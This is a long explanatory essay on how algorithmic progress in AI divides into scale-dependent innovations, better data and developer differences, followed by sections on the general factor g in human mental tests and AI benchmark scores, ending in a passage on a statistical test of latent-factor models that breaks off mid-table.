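In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild the total from individual innovations. They started with *ablation* experiments, replacing one modern component at a time with its older equivalent and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Their test model was a small *transformer*, the network design that has dominated language modelling since its introduction in 2017.

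Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function, the rule that decides how strongly each unit responds, saved 17%. A newer way of encoding word order saved 44%, and moving a normalisation step to an earlier point in each layer saved 87%. Changing the schedule for the learning rate made less than 5% difference. (A saving of 44% here means that the old version needed 1.44 times as much compute.)

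The gains also did not multiply. The separate experiments implied that reverting four components at once would reduce efficiency by a factor of about 3.5, but it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit. Removing components one at a time and multiplying the losses will therefore overstate their combined gain.

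The full modern transformer needed six to eight times less compute than an LSTM, the leading earlier design, depending on the version of the paper. Adding published estimates for innovations outside the paper's own experiments brought the total explained gain to less than a factor of 100, which left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the gap widens with scale. With C for training compute and 1.9 for the unavoidable loss, the fitted curves were

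LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

To match the loss of a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or C^0.39. This factor therefore grows about 2.4 times with every tenfold increase in C. In the experiments, it was about 6 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A transformer without the later refinements had nearly the same exponent as a modern one, so the refinements reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at every scale tested.

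The other innovation that depended on scale was a change in how to divide extra compute between model size and training text. A rule published in 2020 put most of it into larger models. In 2022, researchers found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, a recipe named Chinchilla after the model they trained. The old rule wastes little compute near the scales at which its inventors tested it, but the waste grows at larger scales and approaches a factor of ten at the frontier.

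In the version of their paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 6,930-fold gain by 2023. The two scale-dependent innovations contribute a factor of 2,700, and everything else they studied contributes a factor of about 2.6. Because gains multiply, they calculate shares on a logarithmic scale, which gives the two innovations 89% of the gain (log 2,700 divided by log 6,930). The remaining gap between 6,930 and 22,000 is a factor of 3.2. They suggest that better data, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and many small innovations might explain it.

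The total of 6,930 is very uncertain. The experiments used under 10^18 FLOP, and the totals come from extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. A later revision lowers the total to 3,360, and raising or lowering the gap between the two exponents by a quarter gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent innovations supply most of the gain in all these variants, so that finding is more secure than any particular total.

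It also conflicts with an estimate in the 2024 paper, where Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with a 9.6-fold gain, or about 23% of all algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale. But their formula assumed that the transformer reduced the avoidable part of the loss by the same percentage at every scale, so its measured advantage could hardly grow. It rose only from 8.4-fold at 10^22 FLOP to 9.6-fold at 10^25. The formula counted anything else the transformer contributed to larger models as part of the fitted yearly trend.

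### No rate without a reference scale

A single invention whose benefit grows with compute can look like a steady series of inventions. Suppose that a new method needs four times less compute than the old one in year 0, and that this advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose also that the leading laboratories increase their compute tenfold every two years and that nobody invents anything else.

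| Year | Compute of leading model | Advantage at that compute | Advantage at year-0 compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 100 | 16 | 4 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 32 | 4 |

An analyst who compares each leading model with the old method will report that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two years, while a laboratory that still has its year-0 budget has gained nothing since year 0. Both results are correct, because the rate of algorithmic progress is defined only for a specified amount of compute and a specified baseline method.

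Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of modern transformers of increasing size. Each uses *mixture of experts*, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but doesn't grow when measured against ordinary transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture of experts doubles efficiency at every scale.

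That assumption may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that found a 7-fold gain from mixture of experts at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20. In both studies, the gain increased with compute. If the assumption is wrong, even more of the measured progress depends on scale.

Forethought also calculates how much the headline rate depends on the reference. According to the first version of the paper, efficiency at the frontier rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, so a forecaster who expects no second switch of that size should expect much slower progress at that scale.

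### How much of it is data

A second argument is that much of the "algorithmic" progress is really better training data. Epoch AI's review credits the best case for this to Beren Millidge. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well, and they spend billions of dollars on it. They also use *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute, so the larger model's contribution appears as an efficiency gain.

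*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports an experiment that separates the two. The researchers took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. They compared the models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. At the largest budget, 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data improved results as much as 12 times more compute, and six years of better recipes as much as 3.7 times more.

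Those factors would multiply to about 44, but when the researchers changed data and recipe together, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Here too the product of the separate gains exceeds the combined gain, although the benchmark scores themselves were close to a simple sum of a data effect and a recipe effect. The yearly gain is also well below the threefold gain in the 2024 paper. The researchers attribute this partly to the small scale of their experiment, where some innovations bring little benefit.

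The split would probably look different for larger models. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, whereas a large one may do better with a bigger and dirtier collection. Forethought cites a paper which found that the benefit of filtering falls as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so the same innovations could be credited mostly to better data in a small experiment and mostly to better architecture at the frontier.

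The results also depend on the choice of test. One of the newer collections, the Pile, did much worse than the 2019 collection, probably because its scientific papers, patents and computer code helped little with questions in everyday English. Gundlach and colleagues compared models by their loss on a fixed body of text and ran no experiments on data quality. Their 89% for scale-dependent innovations and the 12-fold gain from data are therefore not shares of the same total.

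### Faster estimates for catching up

Later studies of how quickly developers can match an existing capability with less compute often find more than a threefold gain a year. Epoch AI's review lists a median of 16-fold from a 2025 study by Aaron Scher, and 6-fold, 10-fold and 20-fold from three methods in a 2025 study by Ho and colleagues. These estimates use benchmark results or a general capability score instead of loss on a fixed text. They also include some gains from *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

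Some methods pick a level of performance and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it falls. With few models at each level, the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute, which implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, a year. Even without such outliers, the error bars in the review run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

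Ho's own best guess, with post-training included, is around tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He finds it reassuring that different approaches all allow for rapid progress. A direct comparison supports at least the lower part of the range. gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, did substantially better than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test with the same amount of training compute, which implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. But the approaches mostly rely on the same kind of observational data about past models, so they could share the same errors, and their agreement is weaker support as a result. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would also be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that the algorithms differ enough to explain that, and he is not convinced that data quality and scale-dependence together make up the difference.

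Catching up is also easier than advancing. Developers can distil an existing model, but doing so does not teach them how to train a model better than the best one available. The cost of last year's capability can therefore fall rapidly while the frontier advances much more slowly.

### Differences between developers

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped the assumption that all laboratories are equally good. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted

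log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The score is the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. All models released in the same period share a period term, and all models from the same company share a developer term. Dividing a term by 0.79 converts it into powers of ten of compute. For example, the last period's term of about 0.69 is equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the first period (10^(0.69/0.79)). Spread over the roughly year and a half between the two periods, that is about 3.5 times a year, close to the 2024 estimate.

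The other two terms capture large differences between companies and between models that an average like this hides. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times more efficiently than small developers, and Microsoft 60 times more efficiently. After adjusting for company and period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. On a mathematics benchmark, it would have needed 186 times as much. Two models that one company released in the same months can differ in efficiency by more than the whole industry's measured progress over the period.

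"Secret sauce" is also a name for what is left over. Mertens and colleagues list fine-tuning methods, good data, larger teacher models and skilled engineering as possible ingredients, but their regression cannot separate them. The estimate of 60 for Microsoft may largely reflect its Phi models, which are small and were trained partly on synthetic text. If so, the estimate includes the contribution of the larger models that generated the text, which the compute figures leave out. The regression also assumes the same slope on compute for every developer, so it does not allow a developer's advantage to vary with scale.

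For the best models, efficiency mattered less than scale. Between the first and last periods, the compute of the top-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold, and scale accounted for 77% of the top score at the start and 88% at the end. Among models that used less compute, efficiency mattered more than scale. The compute that the major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold, or about 8,000-fold with small developers included.

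### Forecasting with the total

The aggregate is still useful for forecasting. Someone who expects compute, data work and research to keep growing as they have can extrapolate the total to estimate how capable the leading models will be in two years, without knowing what is in it. The total is also easier to estimate than its parts. When Ho and his co-authors tried to divide progress between more efficient use of parameters and more efficient use of data, small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse the answer, while the overall rate stayed much more stable. In the earlier example, swapping the 12-month and 24-month doubling times changes both parts, but effective compute still doubles every 8 months.

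The forecast goes wrong when one part stops growing. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and measured efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows twelvefold. If compute then stops growing, extrapolating the efficiency trend still gives a 243-fold gain over five years. But if half of the efficiency growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from running the same methods at larger sizes, efficiency will grow only about 1.7-fold a year (the square root of 3), or about 16-fold over five years. Forethought's comparison of 7 and 13 months suggests that half is a reasonable rough figure, at least at the scale it considers.

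Proposals to limit the largest training runs depend on the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. One proposed international agreement would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP and also restrict research on algorithms, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. Forethought argues that a cap would remain more effective than this rate suggests if most past gains depended on scale. It also argues that the opposite policy, letting compute grow while holding back algorithmic research, would work less well than its supporters hope, because even a crude transformer would beat an LSTM so decisively at today's scales that researchers could hardly fail to notice. Both arguments assume that gains from post-training also depend on scale, which Forethought thinks is likely but cannot demonstrate.

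The same uncertainty affects forecasts of a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves ever faster without more compute. Progress accelerates if efficiency doubles more than once each time cumulative research effort doubles. Existing estimates of the number of doublings lie on both sides of one, and they assume that efficiency has grown threefold a year. If it has grown tenfold a year instead, with the same research effort, the estimates would roughly double. Crediting half of that growth to larger training runs would then halve them.

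Ho considers an explosion less likely than he did before looking into the evidence, but he doesn't rule it out. Better data might get around the limit on compute, and he notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Forethought adds that scale-dependence also makes the past a worse guide, since a much larger fixed budget might make it possible to find algorithms that nobody could have found at today's scales.

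Data could stop improving while compute keeps growing. Most of the collections in the 2019–2025 experiment are different selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much better a selection can get. The experiment did not address whether synthetic text can replace new web pages.

Forecasts about who will be able to build a given system need yet another part of the total. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has mainly benefited developers with large budgets and has been slow for small models. Mertens and colleagues found that small models became much cheaper for a fixed score. The two results are compatible if small developers gained mostly from good data and from larger models they could learn from, neither of which Gundlach and colleagues tested. In that case, how quickly a capability spreads to small developers depends on their access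 to other people's models and data, which a single yearly rate for algorithms does not measure.

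## One factor behind many test scores: people and AI models

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and to be better at telling musical pitches apart. Psychologists have since found this pattern of positive correlations, called the *positive manifold*, across many tests and populations. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that the first principal component of a set of mental tests typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in scores. Spearman attributed the pattern to a single latent variable, general intelligence or *g*, which he thought of as a kind of mental energy.

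Positive correlations alone would not justify that inference, since several overlapping causes could also produce them. Spearman relied on a more specific pattern. If each score equals the test's loading times g, plus something peculiar to that test, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

r12 = λ1 × λ2

Suppose the loadings are 0.9 for classics, 0.8 for French, 0.7 for mathematics and 0.4 for pitch. Classics then correlates at 0.63 with mathematics and 0.36 with pitch, and French at 0.56 and 0.32. The ratio is 1.75 in both cases. For any four tests,

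r13 × r24 = r14 × r23

Spearman called a table with this property a *hierarchy*. He expected causes shared by only some tests, such as a large vocabulary, to upset the ratios, so he treated a good hierarchy as proof of a general factor.

### Thomson's dice

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, built a counterexample out of dice. Each of ten imaginary tests was a set of dice, and a boy's score on it was the total that they showed. Two tests with some dice in common correlate at

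shared dice / √(dice in the first test × dice in the second)

One pair of tests, for example, had 20 and 21 dice and shared 5, which gives a correlation of 0.24. Nothing in the design resembled a general factor. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test, and the other 36 counted towards two to five tests each.

Thomson and his students threw all the dice 36 times, to imitate a class of 36 boys, and applied Spearman's criterion to the scores. The criterion measures how closely the columns of the correlation table rise and fall together, and its value is 1 for a perfect hierarchy. It averaged 1.04 after Spearman's correction for sampling error, which can push the result above 1, and 1.01 on a stricter version. Thomson also calculated the correlations for a design in which 19 dice counted towards every test. The two tables differed by only 0.016 on average, and he estimated that telling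 them apart would take more than a thousand subjects.

Spearman objected that the arrangement was contrived. Thomson agreed that it was not random, but replied that it still met Spearman's criterion, as would many other arrangements. He concluded only that the correlations left open whether general ability was real.

### Random samples of many small causes

In later work Thomson no longer needed a special arrangement. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sets out the mature version. The mind contains N small, independent elements, which Thomson called *bonds*, and each test draws on a random share of them. If one test draws on a share p1 and another on a share p2, the chance that both use a given bond is p1 × p2, so they have about p1 × p2 × N bonds in common. The dice formula then gives

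r12 = p1p2N / √(p1N × p2N) = √p1 × √p2

This is Spearman's formula, with √p as the loading. Four tests that draw on shares of 0.64, 0.36, 0.25 and 0.16 have these expected correlations:

| | Test B (0.36) | Test C (0.25) | Test D (0.16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A (0.64) | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Test B (0.36) | | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Test C (0.25) | | | 0.20 |

One factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 exactly reproduces all six correlations among the four tests, even though no general cause exists and fewer than 1% of the bonds contribute to all four.

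The match is exact only on average, because which bonds two tests share is random. With 1,000 bonds, the correlation between A and B will usually fall within 0.03 of 0.48, but with 50 it can easily be off by 0.1. Many small causes therefore reproduce the correlations expected from a single cause more closely than a few large causes do.

In this model, g measures a pupil's total over all the bonds. That total correlates at 0.8 with test A, 0.6 with B, 0.5 with C and 0.4 with D, which are the loadings above. The summary claim is therefore true, even though the common-cause claim is false.

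Tredoux thinks Thomson conceded most of what Spearman wanted. In Thomson's theory, any bond can contribute to any test, so Tredoux argues that each bond is already a piece of general ability and that the loadings come from how much each test demands, not from the laws of chance. He also doubts that a set of independent bonds could describe thinking, since the steps in a hard problem depend on one another and something has to coordinate them. Thomson never committed himself to what a bond physically is, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen considered the theory too vague to refute directly.

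Tredoux is right that the total deserves to be called general, but whether it is one thing still matters when somebody tries to raise it. A drug that raised a single underlying g would improve the four scores in the proportions 8, 6, 5 and 4, whereas a lesson that strengthened a few dozen bonds would improve scores on whichever tests used them.

Test scores have not settled whether the single-factor model or Thomson's bonds model is correct. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived Thomson's theory in a modern form. A later paper, *Measuring mental capacity*, shows how to fit the bonds model to data and concludes that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, even though they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

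### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, known as *mutualism*. Abilities start out independent, and they become correlated because each one helps the others to develop. A good memory makes it easier to learn words, and a child who knows more words remembers more of what she reads. In a simple version with four abilities, each settles at its own limit K plus a contribution from the other three:

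x1 = K1 + 0.2 × (x2 + x3 + x4)

and likewise for x2, x3 and x4. Solving the four equations together gives

x1 = (K1 + 0.5 × (K1 + K2 + K3 + K4)) / 1.2

Every ability now depends on the sum of all four limits. If the limits are independent and equally variable, every pair of abilities correlates at 0.67, as if one factor had a loading of 0.82 on each. As in Thomson's model, the factor is a total, but training has different effects. Raising the limit for one ability by 1 raises that ability by 1.25 and each of the others by 0.42.

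Kovacs and Conway's *process overlap theory*, from 2016, also explains the correlations by shared elements, but the sharing isn't random. Tests on many subjects require a few general processes, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions, as well as skills specific to the subject. The general processes act as a bottleneck. A pupil who can keep track of half the problems in a geometry test, and has the spatial skill to solve 90% of those, will get 45% right. Perfect spatial skill would raise her score only to 50%. The same limitation lowers her score in a reading test, so scores on the two tests correlate across pupils. But tests differ in which general processes they need, and no single process has to be used in all of them.

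### What the evidence for a real g shows

Defenders of g point out that it hardly depends on the choice of tests. Krakauer cites a study in which separately constructed sets of tests meant to measure different abilities yielded general factors that correlated above 0.95. This is strong evidence against the idea that each set of tests creates its own g. But Thomson's formula predicts the same result. If one set contains tests A and B and another contains C and D, the correlations between the sets still equal the products of the same loadings, so the two general factors should agree perfectly apart from sampling error.

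General intelligence also predicts health and success at school and work. This makes it useful and shows that the tests measure more than skill at taking tests. But most jobs also draw on many abilities, so a total of many elements should predict success in them well too, as U predicted marks in the school example.

Twin studies also show that different abilities largely share their genetic influences. In Thomson's model, each bond could have its own genes. Two tests that shared bonds would then share the genes behind those bonds, and the genetic parts of the two scores would correlate at √p1 × √p2, like the scores themselves. Under mutualism, a gene that raises the limit of one ability also raises all the other abilities. Genetic correlations are good evidence that the overlap does not come from schooling alone, but because both models can produce them, they do not show that the genes act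 through a single mechanism.

Better evidence would come from changing one ability and tracking the rest. Mutualism predicts that training one ability gradually improves the others. Thomson's model predicts gains only on tests that use the trained bonds. If g is a single cause, teaching a child one test should not change her other scores unless the teaching changes g itself. Such experiments take years with children, and researchers cannot vary a child's brain at will. AI developers choose a model's size and training data, so AI models provide a kind of evidence that psychologists lack.

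### Benchmarks as mental tests

Researchers test AI models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. These scores also form a positive manifold. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other areas, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding benchmark.

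Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to AI models' benchmark scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it resembles a general factor. Epoch AI compared each component with components from random data of the same shape. The second component was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

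The second component gave positive weights to benchmarks on which a model operates a computer or carries out a long task, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

Most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled in the missing scores with averages from the five most similar models. As with interpolation in the European gene maps, this probably strengthens the main pattern somewhat, because it assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks would have similar scores on the others.

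Epoch AI describes two kinds of world that would produce the same first component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, every ability takes separate work, but customers want all of them and developers can afford to improve them all together. Only the deep world supports the claim that one ability is the common cause of the scores. In the contingent world, the common cause is the developer's budget, and the effect of a larger budget depends on what the developer spends it on.

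Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding tasks that a model carries out independently, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI does not consider this very strong evidence. It gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data, though such training might still improve unrelated skills. A better test would be a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer had trained for. If the general component predicted scores on that benchmark, that would favour the deep world. This test is difficult to carry out because outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on.

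### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Once models score close to 100% on a benchmark, it no longer separates them, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way of joining many benchmarks into one scale, which Epoch AI uses for its Capabilities Index. The method comes from *item response theory*, which education researchers developed to compare pupils who had sat different exams. In essence,

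log-odds of score = slope of benchmark × (capability of model − difficulty of benchmark)

Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. Epoch AI estimates them from the scores, along with the capabilities and the slopes.

Here is a small example of how the joining works, with every slope set to 1. Model B scores 88% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one, which are log-odds of 2 and −1, so the new benchmark is 3 units harder. Model A took only the old benchmark and scored 50%, or log-odds of 0, which puts it 2 units below B. Model C took only the new one and scored 73%, or log-odds of 1, which puts it 2 units above B. The index therefore places C 4 units above A, even though they never took the same test.

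This calculation assumes that both benchmarks measure the same ability, so the index cannot be evidence that they do. If B were 1 unit weaker in the new benchmark's subject than in general, the method would overestimate that benchmark's difficulty by 1 unit, and therefore overestimate C's capability too. When many models link two benchmarks, such differences tend to cancel out, unless most of the linking models share the same weakness. Epoch AI reports that the index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, but it calculates the index from those same benchmarks.

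The index works well as a summary. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that estimated capability rose in a straight line over time, although the fit used no data on dates or computing power. Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks and publishes separate scales for mathematics and software engineering. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field.

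### Why pooling years raises the correlations

Newer AI models are better than older ones at almost everything, and this alone can produce a general factor. Imagine two benchmarks that test unrelated skills. Among models from the same year, scores on each vary with a standard deviation of 5 points and do not correlate at all. A few years later, developers have raised the average on both by 20 points. If an analyst pools equal numbers of models from the two years, each benchmark has a variance of 25 within years and 100 between years, and the covariance is 100. The correlation is

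100 / (25 + 100) = 0.8

Pooling years also hides real differences between subjects. If two mathematics benchmarks correlated at 0.5 within each year, pooling would raise their correlation to 0.9, only slightly above the 0.8 it would produce for unrelated skills. This could partly explain why the gap between Epoch AI's medians of 0.68 and 0.79 is small.

Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures. One of its benchmarks, METR Time Horizons, measures the length of tasks a model can complete and covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models so far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test. Another benchmark, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, whose order might well differ between benchmarks.

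Krakauer analyzed the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. To remove the time trend, he then fitted a straight line to the scores on each benchmark by release date and kept only how far each model fell above or below the line. All ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. Progress over time therefore explains only part of the general factor. But models released in the same month still differ in size and budget, so the remaining factor could exist in either a deep or a contingent world.

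### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer also argues that the general factor rose and then fell. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. He attributes the fall to specialisation, as laboratories moved from just building larger versions of the same design to adding new architectures, tools and training for particular skills.

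Another explanation is that the later models were closer to each other in overall ability. If five benchmarks all correlate equally at r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + 4r)/5. Shares of 92% and 77% imply that r fell from 0.90 to about 0.71. The benchmarks' shared variance was then 9 times the variance specific to each benchmark in the earlier group, and 2.5 times in the later one. If the specific variance stayed the same, shrinking the spread in overall ability by about half would explain the whole fall in the first component's share, without any specialisation. The spread could easily have shrunk that much, because the weakest of the 19 models belongs to the earlier group, and the average score rose from 59% to 80%, which leaves less room for differences near the top.

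The figures for later models are weaker still. On four benchmarks, the first component's share was 64% after September 2024, but only four models had complete scores. Krakauer compared the second component with random data in seven analyses and never found a clear difference. He acknowledges that a second dimension is only a suggestion until there are more data.

He also subtracted the first component, which left seven of the ten correlations negative and an average correlation of −0.24. Krakauer interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs, in which a model gains one skill at the expense of another. Most of this effect comes from the subtraction itself. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero. Five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −1/4, whatever they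 measure.

Competition mathematics, however, still correlated at 0.59 with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic at 0.53 with coding. These correlations suggest that there are narrower groups of abilities beneath the general factor, as psychologists find in people, but 19 models are too few to establish this.

### Model size as the common cause

Model size is an obvious candidate for a common cause, and researchers can measure it without looking at any benchmark. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this idea with 4,395 openly available models, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Each model had scores on 19 tasks, including logic puzzles, counting objects and detecting sarcasm.

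In an ordinary factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. The size of the AI models explained 47% of the variation in this factor. Kearns concludes in an Oxford master's thesis that the general factor is an illusion and mainly a proxy for size.

Kearns then combined factor analysis with scaling laws. In this combined approach, an AI model's size influences five abilities, which determine its scores along an S-shaped curve that levels off at the top and bottom. The dominant factor disappeared, replaced by three that accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance and two minor ones. Kearns associates the first with simple counting and parsing, the second with common sense and some reasoning, and the third with keeping track of many steps.

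However, the change to an S-shaped curve caused nearly all of the split, not the addition of size. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The factors in these models can also correlate, so a general ability may still show up in those correlations. A simpler calculation in the thesis gives a better idea of what size explains. When Kearns predicted each task's scores from size alone and subtracted the predictions, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the positive manifold remained.

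Even if size accounted for the whole factor, the common-cause claim would still be true. Kearns calls the factor illusory because size is a design choice, not a capability. That is a fair objection to calling the factor intelligence, but size is still a single thing that affects all the scores, and researchers can measure it independently of them. Psychologists have never had a candidate cause of g that they could simply look up. The intervention claim is more doubtful, because developers usually train larger models on more text too, and enlarging a model without adding text would improve its scores less.

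Kearns also tested how well the estimated abilities predict performance on a new task. For each task in turn, he estimated abilities from the other 18, learned how they relate to the hidden task from the lowest 80% of that task's scores, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for his combined model and 1.47 for *observational scaling laws*, an earlier method that uses principal components as the abilities, but the difference was not statistically significant. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56, so an AI model's scores on other tasks appear to predict its performance on a new task much better than its size does.

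### One scale or four

A single scale works less well when it includes people. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than guess on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse. One scale can't fit both results, because it would have to place a person both above and below the same model.

A 2026 extension of the Epoch index therefore gives every test-taker, human or machine, four abilities, and gives each benchmark a separate loading on each ability. The abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. The leading AI models ranked above every human group, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge, but about level with capable non-experts and below experts on abstract puzzles. The four-ability model also predicted left-out scores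 much better than the single scale did.

The scores alone could not determine the four axes. The average test-taker had results on only about 6% of the benchmarks, and repeated fits produced different sets of axes. The fits produced a consistent set only after the modellers required experts to be at least as good as ordinary people at everything and assumed that new releases in a model family tend to improve. Even then, four out of ten runs placed the human groups differently, which shifted the forecast dates for AI overtaking them by months to years. Rotation causes the same difficulty in factor analysis.

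A single score can also hide large differences between AI models. If two models have the same index, one might be 1 unit above its average at operating a computer and 1 unit below it at mathematics, while the other has the opposite profile. On benchmarks where a model of average strength would score 50%, the first would score 73% for computer use and 27% for mathematics, and the second would score the reverse. Using the index loses little accuracy when predicting an average over many kinds of task, but someone who wants to know whether a model can do one particular job needs its results on that job.

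The difference also matters for forecasts. In a deep world, a rising index would imply progress even on tasks that nobody has trained models to do. In a contingent world, Epoch AI expects capabilities to keep improving across the board only as long as developers can keep paying for each improvement separately.

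## Life satisfaction and mortality: a test of the one-factor reading

Correlations among test scores cannot distinguish one common cause from many small ones, but variables outside the test sometimes can. In *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2022) worked out what a single latent variable would imply for any other measured variable. They applied the result to answers on the five-statement Satisfaction with Life Scale and deaths over the following four years. The five answers correlate well enough for psychologists to treat them as measurements of one thing, but their relationships with mortality were inconsistent with that interpretation.

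### Basic and structural factor models

Let X_i be a person's answer to item i of a questionnaire, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The *basic* one-factor model is

X_i = λ_i·η + e_i

where η is the latent variable, λ_i is the item's loading, and e_i is whatever is peculiar to that answer. Psychologists usually check whether this model reproduces the correlations between the items. If it does, they add up the answers and study the causes and effects of the total.

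That last step relies on a stronger model, which VanderWeele and Vansteelandt call *structural*. In a structural model, the items do not affect anything else, and other things affect the items only through η. Suppose people who are satisfied with their living conditions live longer because good housing protects their health, whatever they think of the rest of their lives. The structural model is then false, yet the correlations between the items may be exactly what the basic model predicts. Even if only one of the five items, or whatever causes it, affected survival, the total would still predict survival because the items are correlated.

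### The ratio test

Let Z be any variable outside the questionnaire, such as a treatment or a later death, and let E(X_i | z) be the average answer to item i among people with Z = z. In a structural model, Z is related to the items only by way of η, so

E(X_i | z) = λ_i·E(η | z)

Subtracting the same equation for a second group, z*, and dividing by the loading gives

[E(X_i | z) − E(X_i | z*)] / λ_i = E(η | z) − E(η | z*)

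The right-hand side is the same for every item, so the left-hand side must be too. For any outside variable, dividing the difference it makes to each item by that item's loading should give the same result for every item. We can check this without observing η.

Suppose that an employer measures job satisfaction with three items. It compares people who later left with people who stayed, and it also gives a bonus to a random half of the staff. The differences are in standard deviations:

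| Item | Loading | Leavers minus stayers | Divided by loading | Bonus minus no bonus | Divided by loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My work is interesting | 0.8 | −0.40 | −0.5 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| My pay is fair | 0.6 | −0.30 | −0.5 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| I like my colleagues | 0.4 | −0.20 | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.2 |

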